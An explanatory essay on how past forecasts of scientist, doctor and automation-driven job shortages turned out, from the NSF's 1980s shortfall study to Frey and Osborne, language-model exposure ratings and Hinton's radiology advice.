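In the late 1980s, analysts at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American agency that funds much basic research, warned that the country would be short 675,000 scientists and engineers. Peter House, who ran the agency's policy research division, had worked on the question since 1985. Mervis reports in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* that people used the number to argue for more government spending on science education and research.

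Based on past births, the number of 22-year-olds was about to fall. The NSF's director, Erich Bloch, told a Senate committee that if young people went on choosing science and engineering at the 1983 rate, the country would produce nearly 700,000 fewer bachelor's degrees in those fields over twenty years. Marr transcribed Bloch's speaking notes in *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s*.

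Fewer degrees is not the same as a shortage. To get from one to the other, the analysts needed a figure for how many graduates the economy would want, and they used the number it had recently produced. West (1992), in *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed*, reports experts' testimony that the study took the peak supply of 1984–86 as its indicator of future demand. In outline, the sum was:

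*shortfall* = Σ (*degrees in a peak year* − *projected degrees in year t*)

In a hypothetical example, if universities awarded 200,000 degrees in a peak year and 170,000 in each later year, the shortfall would be 30,000 a year and 600,000 after twenty years. The result would be the same whether employers doubled their hiring or stopped hiring. The total also grows every year that degrees stay below the peak, so a longer forecast makes the shortage look worse. In its working draft, the NSF put the total shortfall at 540,000 by 2000 and 675,000 by 2006, an increase of only 22,500 a year.

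The study did not model demand. It included no employers, jobs or wages, and not even the growth target that the Mediterranean planners had started from. People inside the NSF knew that demand mattered, and someone had written on a 1985 briefing paper about doctorates that "Shortage depends on demand as well as supply."

The calculation also covered only a small part of the supply. Myles Boylan, in a draft paper on manpower modelling also in Marr, put the yearly flow of new graduates at less than 8 percent of all employed scientists and engineers in 1982. If a tenth of those graduates were missing, that year's supply would fall by less than 1 percent. An unknown number of trained people also moved into and out of scientific jobs every year, and more of them probably moved in when demand was strong. Boylan considered the lack of data on these moves a major problem for any model.

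The number grew as people repeated it. A task force chartered by Congress wrote in 1988 of a shortfall of up to 560,000 by 2010. The *Chronicle of Higher Education* changed the date to 2000. A women's college association then put the shortfall at about 750,000 in a press release, and a Maryland newspaper printed that figure in 1990.

### The congressional inquiry

In April 1992 a House subcommittee chaired by Howard Wolpe held a hearing on the study, which witnesses called "seriously flawed". They testified that the shortage, forecast to begin in the late 1980s, had never materialised and that many fields had a surplus of trained workers. The study had never estimated how many scientists employers would hire, so a better job market would not have vindicated it. Still, five years was a short test of a warning that reached into the next century, and a recession had just weakened the job market.

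House replied that the study described a hypothetical situation and was never meant to forecast actual supply and demand. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defends its projections the same way, but the defence is less convincing here. Under questioning, House admitted boasting in a book about how widely government, universities and the press had accepted the study's assumptions. Walter Massey, who had replaced Bloch as director, said that others had used the projection "well beyond its limited utility".

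Wolpe blamed Bloch's ambition for a larger education budget and wishful thinking about the demand for technical workers. Motive is hard to prove, but an agency that pays to train scientists clearly gains from a forecast that the country will need more of them. Richard Ellis, who directed manpower studies for an association of engineering societies, told the subcommittee that many experts had simply presumed the findings had no merit. He thought spreading them still did serious damage because they misled the public about the real issues in technology policy.

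The NSF started a programme to improve its research methods. Establishing how many students had chosen science because of the warning is as hard as establishing how the Mediterranean plans affected enrolment.

### A surplus of 145,000 doctors

In the mid-1960s the US federal health department announced that the country lacked 50,000 doctors, and Congress accepted the figure almost at once, according to *The Expanding Physician Supply and Health Policy* (Ginzberg, Brann and colleagues, 1981). Ginzberg and colleagues wrote that such numbers were "relatively easy to manufacture". Eli Ginzberg had been one of only two people at a 1966 conference to question the need for more doctors, and a professor of medicine there was appalled to hear an economist raise the matter.

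Congress paid for new medical schools and gave existing ones grants if they admitted more students. The number of schools rose from 89 in 1965 to 127 in 1982, and first-year enrolment rose from about 9,000 to more than 17,000. In 1976 Congress declared the doctor shortage over. Students admitted under the old policy kept graduating, and analysts in the early 1980s expected the number of new doctors entering practice to keep rising until about 1990.

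The year Congress declared the shortage over, the health department set up the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee (GMENAC) to work out how many doctors the country would need. In 1980 the committee forecast a surplus of 70,000 doctors by 1990 and 145,000 by 2000. *The Physician Workforce of the United States* (Green, Dodoo and colleagues, 2004) describes the committee's work as probably the most thorough attempt anyone had made to relate the number of doctors to the need for them.

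The committee's forecast of supply was good. To make it, the committee started with the number of existing doctors, subtracted deaths and retirements, and added the expected graduates and immigrants, counting each hospital trainee as 0.35 of a doctor. It forecast 643,000 doctors for 2000. The actual number, counted the same way, was 674,000, so the forecast was 4.6 percent too low. (The table in Green and colleagues gives 3.3 percent, apparently because it swaps GMENAC's error with that of another forecast.) The accuracy was partly luck. By 1982 medical schools were admitting fewer students than the committee had expected, but more foreign graduates were arriving, which roughly made up the difference.

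Supply is the easier half of the problem, because training takes so long that many of the doctors who will be working in ten years have already qualified or started medical school. Requirements have no such pipeline. GMENAC's panels of experts studied how common each illness was and what treatment patients should get for it, then adjusted the answer to what seemed achievable by 1990. They took away the work that nurses and other staff could do and divided the rest by what one full-time doctor could handle:

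*doctors required = (necessary services − services delegated to others) / services per doctor*

The Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee (GMENAC) estimated that the country would need 466,000 physicians in 1990. The federal Bureau of Health Professions' estimate for the same year was 570,200, or 22 percent more. *Medical Education and Societal Needs* (Ahern, Tarlov and Sloan, 1983) attributes most of the difference to measuring need rather than demand. Alvin Tarlov had chaired GMENAC. The committee estimated how much care people ought to have, while the bureau estimated how much they would use and assumed that use per person would keep rising, since long trends rarely stop abruptly.

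| Forecast for 1990 | Supply | Requirement | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMENAC (need) | 536,000 | 466,000 | 70,000 |
| Bureau of Health Professions (demand) | 591,200 | 570,200 | 21,000 |

The bureau forecast a higher supply because it counted every trainee as a full doctor. Both forecasts show a surplus, but GMENAC's is more than three times as large, because a modest disagreement about supply or requirements greatly changes the gap between them.

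### Were there too many doctors?

GMENAC's estimate for 2000 implies that the country needed 498,000 doctors. It had 674,000 at work, so the surplus by GMENAC's standard was 176,000, even larger than the committee had predicted. Green and colleagues also applied the committee's ratios to 2004. GMENAC thought that one doctor could serve about 523 people on average, but the country had one for every 376, which meant nearly 220,000 too many. For cardiologists, the standard was one per 31,420 people, and the country had one per 13,156.

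Yet visits to doctors' offices rose along with the number of doctors. In 2004, when there was a huge surplus by GMENAC's standard, a draft report for the Council on Graduate Medical Education, a federal advisory body, forecast a shortage of about 85,000 doctors by 2020. Its figures imply a demand for roughly one doctor per 320 people, compared with GMENAC's one per 523. The two bodies may have counted trainees differently, but that could explain only a small part of the difference.

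GMENAC's estimate of requirements failed badly as a forecast of how many doctors Americans would use and pay for. It is harder to say whether it was wrong about how many they needed. Full waiting rooms don't prove that all the care was necessary, and Ginzberg and colleagues had warned in 1981 that doctors with too few patients might keep busy with more surgery, tests and follow-up visits. A 2002 study by Lurie, which Green and colleagues summarise, found that cities with many general doctors per head, such as Miami, did not have better death rates, patient satisfaction or quality of care. The committee may have been right that Americans could have been as healthy with fewer doctors, but its estimate would still have been a poor guide for a student wondering whether there would be work in 2000.

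The Mediterranean planners' assumption about substitution was no more accurate in medicine. In 1980 the United States had about 17,000 nurse practitioners and nurse midwives and 8,800 physician assistants, who do some of the work doctors would otherwise do. By 2004 it had about 115,000 nurse practitioners and 50,000 physician assistants. Survey data from the early 1980s suggested that doctors who employed them handled about 20 percent more visits. GMENAC had allowed for such delegation, which should have reduced the need for doctors, but demand for doctors rose anyway.

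### From surplus to shortage

For most of the next two decades, forecasters agreed with GMENAC that there would be a surplus of doctors. A federal report in 1988 projected a surplus of 70,000 by 2000. In 1994 a researcher, Weiner, applied the staffing levels of health maintenance organisations (insurers that employ or contract with their own doctors and limit the use of care) to the whole country. The projected surplus was 165,000 by 2000, close to GMENAC's figure although the method was quite different.

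The agreement between the two forecasts was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both methods were likely to underestimate how much care patients with ordinary insurance would use. GMENAC used experts' standards of necessary care, and Weiner used the staffing of organisations that had a financial reason to limit care. In 1995, Cooper expected only a modest surplus that would disappear after 2010, because economic growth raises demand for medical care, particularly from specialists.

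In 2000 the Council on Graduate Medical Education was still publishing estimates of a surplus of 115,000 specialists and a shortage of 35,000 general doctors. In a 2004 draft, it reversed its position and predicted that population growth, ageing and heavier use of care would make demand exceed supply. It recommended raising medical school enrolment by 15 percent by 2013 and adding 3,000 training posts a year by 2015.

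Governments acted on the shortage forecasts far more readily than on the surplus forecasts. After the warnings of the 1960s, medical schools nearly doubled their intake. GMENAC advised cutting enrolment by 10 percent, and it never happened:

| Academic year | Students in MD schools | Students in osteopathic schools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | 55,818 | 3,443 | 59,261 |
| 1980–81 | 65,189 | 4,940 | 70,129 |
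| 1990–91 | 65,163 | 6,792 | 71,955 |
| 2000–01 | 66,160 | 10,817 | 76,977 |

Osteopathic schools, which train fully licensed doctors under a separate degree, more than doubled their enrolment. Total enrolment rose by almost 10 percent in the twenty years after GMENAC advised cutting it by that much. The advice may still have had some effect, since MD schools had grown by 17 percent in the five years before 1980 and then stopped growing. But they might have stopped anyway. Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan all asked Congress to cut funding for training health workers, and Ford and Carter did so before GMENAC had reported.

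If the schools had obeyed, the country would have entered the 2000s with fewer doctors, just as official forecasts began to predict a shortage, so it was perhaps lucky that they did not. But the same uneven response makes shortage forecasts more dangerous, because universities, agencies and professions all gain from being told to expand, and nobody has much reason to check the arithmetic. When such a forecast is wrong, it can lead to a glut like the one that follows a shortage in a cobweb cycle, except that the cause is a ministry's decisions rather than students' choices.

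Green and colleagues, writing for the professional body of American family doctors, concluded that it is probably best to avoid predicting shortages or surpluses even moderately far ahead. They also advised its members not to overreact to "the workforce study of the day".

### How to publish a forecast

In April 1980, before GMENAC had finished its work, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Forecasts of Physician Supply and Requirements* pointed out to Congress that forecasters rely on data shaped by past policies, which may no longer apply. It recommended that forecasters state their assumptions, publish alternative forecasts based on different ones, and involve policymakers in the process.

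Twenty years later the NSF and the Sloan Foundation paid for a broader review. A committee of the National Research Council, which does research for the American National Academies, considered how to forecast the supply of and demand for scientists with doctorates. In 2000 it recommended that the NSF neither produce nor sponsor "official" forecasts, because people could suspect a link between the agency's projections and its funding. The committee said the NSF should collect the data and leave the modelling to a separate unit or an outside body. It also discussed having the agency present several outside forecasts side by side, as some publications do for the economy.

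It urged caution about "gap" models, which project supply and demand separately and treat the difference as a shortage or surplus. If engineers become scarce, their pay rises, some people return to engineering, and firms reorganise the work. A gap model leaves this out, so readers may mistake the adjustment the market has to make for a shortage that will happen. GMENAC used this type of model. House's calculation was even cruder, because it used past supply in place of demand.

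The committee questioned assumptions on both sides. It observed that people who use gap models tend to assume that adjustment is very slow, while economists who use conventional models often assume that it is fast without showing how it happens. Psacharopoulos and Moura Castro had disagreed about much the same thing. The committee wanted researchers to measure the speed of adjustment by finding out how strongly pay affects people's decisions to change field and how far employers can redesign research jobs when they can't find the people they want.

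It asked forecasters to say whether a forecast is unconditional (what will happen) or conditional (what would happen if, say, the government spent more on biology). A clear label would have made House's "hypothetical" shortfall much harder to misuse. Forecasters should also project both pay and the number of jobs, show the range of possible outcomes, and later check their assumptions and accuracy.

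The committee thought that one official number could not serve everyone, because different users need to look different distances ahead. Congress and the funding agencies need fairly long projections for each discipline, with the uncertainty stated. Students need to know what the job market will probably look like in a few years, when they will be seeking work. Recent figures on jobs and salaries help them more than an elaborate model does, but the existing figures came out too late to show whether a shortage was already correcting itself. Representatives of students, employers, funding agencies and Congress attended the committee's workshop, and all of them were dissatisfied with the data and forecasts they were getting.

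## Can experts tell which skills machines will take over?

Official job projections mostly assume that technology will keep changing at its past pace. Anyone who doubts that has to turn to people who study what machines can do. These people have been predicting the future of work for almost as long as computers have existed, and two of their predictions are old enough to check and include the reasoning behind them. In 1960, the economist and artificial intelligence pioneer Herbert Simon predicted what the workforce of 1985 would look like. In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that computers could not easily take over driving in traffic.

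### Simon's picture of 1985

*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes at length two forecasts by Simon, one about machines and one about jobs. Simon thought that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations". He expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within about a decade, but thought machines would take much longer to match human eyes, hands and legs.

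He did not expect mass unemployment, because of comparative advantage, the principle that a machine is best used where its lead over people is greatest. In his example, an hour of computer time replaces 1,000 hours of a bookkeeper doing arithmetic but only 100 hours of a stenographer taking dictation. Firms will therefore use the computer for bookkeeping and hire relatively more stenographers, even though the computer is better at both jobs.

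Comparative advantage is a reason to think people will still have work to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. If an hour of computer time costs $50 and replaces 100 hours of dictation, a firm with a computer to spare will pay a stenographer at most 50 cents an hour, and that maximum falls as computing gets cheaper.

Simon concluded that a smaller share of people would work in factory and clerical jobs and a larger share in face-to-face service jobs. He was confident about the shift but "far less confident in conjecturing what these occupations will be", which is what a student would most want to know.

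Levy and Murnane (2004), in *The New Division of Labor*, judged Simon largely right. More than half of employed American adults had blue-collar or clerical jobs in 1970, and less than 40 percent did by the early 2000s. The evidence was less clear in the mid-1980s, Simon's target date, when Hunt and Hunt's *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* still counted clerical jobs as the largest occupational group in the economy. The group's share may have been shrinking even then, but anyone who had avoided office work on Simon's advice would have done so too early.

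Simon's forecast about machines was wrong by decades, which makes it harder to interpret his successful forecast that people would move into personal service. He expected them to move even though machines could do that work too. They moved while machines could not do it, so his reasoning has never been properly tested.

Levy and Murnane also chose Simon with forty years of hindsight. In 1964 a committee that included the two-time Nobel laureate Linus Pauling warned President Johnson that computers would soon create mass unemployment. In the 1990s the management writer Michael Hammer expected firms to eliminate many management jobs as they reorganized around computers, and the sales expert Neil Rackham expected online commerce to eliminate many sales jobs. None of this had happened by 2004. A student in 1964 could not have known to trust Simon's obscure book chapter over the committee's warning.

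### The routine-task theory and the left turn

Levy and Murnane based their prediction on a theory they had developed with the economist David Autor. They argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules and make people more productive in solving unfamiliar problems and in complex communication. Whether computers replace people in a task depends on whether someone can write it down as a procedure, rather than on how much education it takes. Bookkeeping and long-haul truck driving were both jobs for high school graduates in the 1970s, but computers took over much of the bookkeeping and hardly any of the driving.

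| | Routine: follows explicit rules | Non-routine: nobody can state the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Bookkeeping, filing: computers replace workers | Management, legal argument: computers help workers |
| Manual | Repetitive assembly: machines replace workers | Truck driving, cleaning: little direct effect |

A small model shows why the same computer can hurt one worker and help another. Let *R* be the hours of routine work people do, *C* the routine work computers do, and *N* the hours of non-routine work:

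*output* = (*R* + *C*)^(1−β) × *N*^β

Because *R* and *C* add together, the elasticity of substitution between them is infinite, and routine workers' pay falls with the price of computing. An extra hour of non-routine work is worth β × ((*R* + *C*) / *N*)^(1−β), which rises as computers do more. For example, a lawyer with a good search engine gets through more cases. If β is one half and cheap computing quadruples the total amount of routine work, each hour of non-routine work becomes twice as valuable.

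The theory fitted the past well. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* estimates that it could explain 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of the explained shift came from changes in the tasks people did under the same job title, which forecasters cannot detect with fixed skill tables.

To use the theory as a forecast, someone has to decide which tasks have rules that a computer could follow. Levy and Murnane (2005), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, described two kinds of rule. Programmers can write some rules directly, such as those for a kiosk that issues boarding passes. Other rules come from statistics. Analysts at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, fitted an equation to past loans and used fourteen items on the application form to predict who would default. Neither kind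 of rule covered tasks that people can do but can't fully explain, a difficulty the philosopher Michael Polanyi had summed up as "We can know more than we can tell." For example, a driver turning left across oncoming traffic uses sights, sounds and the feel of the brake pedal in ways that nobody can put into words.

*Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* reproduces a passage from the 2004 book in which they wrote that putting a driver's knowledge into software was "at present" enormously difficult. In 2010 Google announced that it had converted several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. The cars went on to cover more than half a million miles without causing an accident, though always with a person ready to take over. By 2025 Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel.

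The engineers gave computers detailed maps, better sensors and huge numbers of examples, and let the software find the patterns, without ever writing down what drivers know. By Levy and Murnane's definition, the result is a statistical rule, like the mortgage equation but vastly larger. So the theory can still be right even though its prediction about driving failed, because driving had learnable rules all along. But defending the theory this way makes it much less useful for forecasting, because nobody can tell whether a task has learnable rules until someone has tried to automate it.

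Although the prediction was wrong about computers, it held up as career advice. Someone who took up truck driving in 2004, believing computers could not do the job, has had more than twenty years of work.

### How Frey and Osborne got to 47 percent

The Google car helped persuade the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, an engineer, that the line between routine and non-routine work was no longer a good guide to what machines could do. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they asked instead which engineering problems still prevented automation.

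They began with a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, where they and a group of machine learning researchers looked at the official descriptions of 70 occupations and asked whether current computer-controlled equipment could do the work, given enough data. An occupation scored 1 only if they thought every task in it was automatable, and 0 otherwise. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about, and 37 of the 70 scored 1.

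Next they named three bottlenecks, kinds of work that they thought machines would find hard for another decade or two, and represented them by nine characteristics from O*NET:

| Bottleneck | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped or awkward spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others |

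A statistical program then learned how the nine scores related to the 70 labels. It gave each occupation a number *f*, which rises the more the occupation resembles those labelled automatable, and turned the number into a probability:

*P*(automatable) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*f*))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of one half, and an *f* of 2 gives 88 percent. Frey and Osborne allowed the relation to be nonlinear, so that persuasion, for example, could matter more at some levels than at others. They checked the program by training it on half the labels and testing its predictions on the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the program ranked the automatable one higher about 89 percent of the time.

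This tested whether the labels followed a consistent pattern. If the experts at the workshop had shared a mistaken idea about what machines could do, the program would have learned the mistake and passed.

Finally, they applied the program to 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs and labeled an occupation "high risk" if its probability of automation was 0.7 or more. The high-risk occupations held 47 percent of American jobs.

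Frey and Osborne's number was not a prediction of job losses, though it became famous as one. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and gave the timescale only as an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They were less cautious elsewhere, describing most workers in transport, logistics and office support as likely to be replaced.

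### What happened to the high-risk jobs

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, examined the method and checked the scores against five years of employment data. They found the labels hard to defend. Experts at the workshop had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the tasks listed for those jobs include interviewing staff and advising on financial systems. The experts had also been asked to assume that enough data existed, which left out a large part of many jobs, because workers often collect the information themselves.

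Across the full set of occupations, those that needed more dexterity or involved more cramped work tended to get higher probabilities of automation, even though these demands were counted as a bottleneck. The 47 percent figure also depends heavily on the cut-off. With Coelli and Borland's employment figures, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the share of jobs at high risk from 64 percent to 31 percent. Arntz and colleagues related the same scores to the tasks that individual workers reported doing and arrived at 9 percent, although Coelli and Borland think much of that gap arises because Arntz and colleagues had only 39 broad groups of occupations.

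Coelli and Borland also checked the scores against employment, testing only whether they were related to which occupations grew. On their own, the scores were related to growth. Between 2013 and 2018, occupations with a probability near 0 grew by about 13 percent on average, and those with a probability near 1 grew by about 6 percent. But when Coelli and Borland also sorted occupations into the four categories of the older routine-task theory, the estimated gap shrank from 6.6 percentage points to 2.7, too small to distinguish from zero, so the scores added little useful information beyond that theory.

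The older theory was only half right. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups, including routine manual work, grew by 11 or 12 percent. The number of personal care aides, an occupation Frey and Osborne had rated high risk, nearly doubled to more than two million.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that generally favours new technology, published a longer check, *Oops*, in 2022. It unfairly treats the 47 percent as a forecast of lost jobs, but its comparison of risk scores with employment is still informative. From 2013 to 2021, occupations with higher risk scores tended to have weaker job growth. The correlation was 0.26, which means the scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in growth. Employment of insurance underwriters, near the top of the risk list, grew by 16 percent, while employment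 of recreational therapists, at the bottom, shrank by 9 percent.

Frey and Osborne can fairly answer that they were describing what machines could do, and that employers may take years to act on it. Their list of bottlenecks is therefore better to test, because it is directly about what machines can do.

### Which bottlenecks gave way?

In 2013 Frey and Osborne put mathematicians in the low-risk group because they develop "new principles", and thought it unlikely that anyone would automate highly creative occupations in the coming decades. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the work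 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that Claude far outpaced him towards the end.

Frey and Osborne thought creativity was safe from automation because, although computers can easily produce something new, it is hard to state what people value clearly enough to put it in a program. Mathematics is an exception, since a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Nobody ever wrote down what people value in stories and jokes, but language models learned to imitate both from examples. Levy and Murnane had made the same mistake about driving, and Frey and Osborne had noticed it in that case.

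Mathematicians do more than prove theorems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for understanding. We also can't infer from AI's proofs how many mathematicians universities will hire.

Social intelligence is no longer a bottleneck to automation in text. Frey and Osborne's evidence for that bottleneck in 2013 was that chat programs kept failing to pass for people in an annual contest. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges talk by text to a person and a program for five minutes. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a character. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal* (2023), Frey and Osborne accepted that AI could now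 handle many online interactions, but expected work that depends on meeting people in person to be harder to replace.

Physical work has been the hardest for machines to take over. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. But this was a proof of concept, and production lines are among the most orderly workplaces. The same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

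Frey and Osborne had expected the opposite order. They forecast an early wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, then a slowdown while engineers worked on dexterity, and a later wave when machines acquired creative and social skills. In 1960, Simon correctly predicted that machines would take over the work of the brain before that of the hands and legs, but he was about half a century too early, so a student who had followed his timing would have done worse than one who ignored him.

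Engineers can also get round a bottleneck without solving it. Langlois explains that Simon saw two ways to make a machine work in a difficult setting. Engineers can build a more adaptable machine, or they can simplify the setting, as railway companies did when they laid track across rough country. Amazon's warehouse robots could find their way by reading bar-code stickers that people had put on the floor. Whether such a redesign succeeds depends on customers as much as on engineering. Cash machines took over much of the bank teller's job, but the automat, a restaurant that served food from coin-operated compartments, failed to replace waiters. An engineer who asks only whether a machine could do the job as people do it now will overlook both the possibility of redesigning the job and how customers might respond.

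### Exposure to language models

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers started rating occupations again. The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI. The team rated tasks instead of whole occupations, and called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs to do it with no loss of quality. Exposure therefore covers both replacing workers and speeding them up.

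They separated tasks that a chatbot could speed up by itself from tasks that would also need extra software built around the model. Their middle measure counts the second kind at half weight:

*exposure* = share exposed to a chatbot alone + ½ × share that needs extra software

Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, of which 6 are exposed to a chatbot alone and 8 more are exposed only with extra software. Its exposure is 30 percent if only the first group counts, 70 percent if both groups count in full, and 50 percent on the middle measure. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half. Like Frey and Osborne, they did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology.

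The two sets of ratings imply different advice for students. Frey and Osborne found that the risk fell steeply as wages and education rose, whereas Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations were generally more exposed. A teenager who chose university in 2013 because degree-level work looked safe would have graduated a few years before experts began rating much of that work as highly exposed.

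Even when an exposure rating is accurate, the effect on jobs is uncertain. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to translate a document and the price falls by half. Translators will have 50 percent more work if customers order three times as many translations, but 25 percent less if they order one and a half times as many. The effect depends on how customers respond to the lower price, which exposure ratings don't measure.

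The strongest sign that the ratings predict hiring comes from young workers. Using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, suggests that AI replaces the book knowledge of new graduates more than it replaces what people learn on the job, which is close to Polanyi's point about knowledge that people cannot put into words. If so, a single rating for each occupation hides the most important difference, which is experience, because a new accountant and a senior one get the same score.

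Other researchers see little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found that the American mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT's release. These results can all be true, because workers in their early twenties in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force, and a firm can stop recruiting juniors without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff.

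The harder dispute is over the cause. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm, so a bad year for the whole company cannot explain their result, but a shock that hit junior office jobs in particular still could.

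The question was still open in November 2026, when the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers attributed the gap to employers not hiring people rather than to layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause. The estimate is only as reliable as its assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did before 2020.

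### How far apart are today's forecasts?

Experts rate exposure to automation based on current machines or ones they expect soon. For a child now starting school, what machines can do in the 2040s matters more, and people who follow AI closely disagree by decades about when machines will gain particular capabilities.

Anthropic's surveys, published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it would improve. Anthropic's staff see new models before anyone else, but they also chose to work at a company whose value depends on rapid progress.

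In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked when AI would reach a much broader milestone, outperforming professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Both medians assume that AI reaches the milestone this century.

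A single great discovery requires far less than beating professionals at everything, so someone could consistently hold both views. But the two views lead to very different advice for a five-year-old. If the panel's medians are right, the child will start work in 2043 and the milestone will come four to seven years later, when the child still has close to four decades of working life left.

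## How did the advice to learn to code and to stop training radiologists turn out?

In the 2010s, students heard career advice based on predictions about technology, including to learn to code and to stay out of radiology, the branch of medicine that interprets X-rays and other scans. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now".

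### Hinton's prediction and Hinton's advice

As a radiology resident recalled in The New Republic in 2024, Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates this prediction from the advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton knew as much as anyone about whether software could learn to read an image. But whether to stop training radiologists also depends on what else they do, how many scans patients will have and who may sign the report, and Hinton had no special knowledge of those things.

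Hinton's forecast at least covered the right period for someone deciding whether to become a radiologist. An American radiologist spends four years in medical school, a year in general medicine, four years as a radiology resident and one or two more in a subspecialty. A student who entered medical school in 2016 would finish in 2026 or 2027, as Hinton's ten years ended.

That student would have no trouble finding work. The number of active American radiologists grew by about 10 percent over the decade, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiologist jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. For other periods, AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* gives growth of 12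 percent for 2010–22, only slightly faster than the population, and the American College of Radiology gives 17 percent for 2014–23. Pay has risen 48 percent since 2015, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, but consumer prices rose by about a third in that time, so the real increase was smaller.

If American hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, they would have lost five classes of new radiologists by 2026. They were taking on more than a thousand residents a year, so the loss would have been very roughly 6,000 radiologists out of about 38,000. A hospital that resumed training then would have had to wait until about 2032 for its next fully trained radiologist.

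Some medical students did turn away from radiology. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* reports that, of 101 medical students surveyed in São Paulo, 26 had considered radiology and 11 of those had dropped the idea because of AI. In another survey, *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, 27 of 281 students said AI would change their choice of specialty and 95 said it might. These numbers probably overstate the effect, because it is easier to change a survey answer than a career. Meanwhile, American hospitals offered 33 percent more radiology residencies in 2025 than in 2010. Radiology is among the most competitive specialties, so when one student turned away, another probably took the place. The advice therefore hardly changed the supply of radiologists, and it mostly hurt the people who followed it.

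### Why the work did not run out

New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025) excerpts a *New York Times* article in which the economist David Autor says predictions that AI will take jobs often "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do". Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work.

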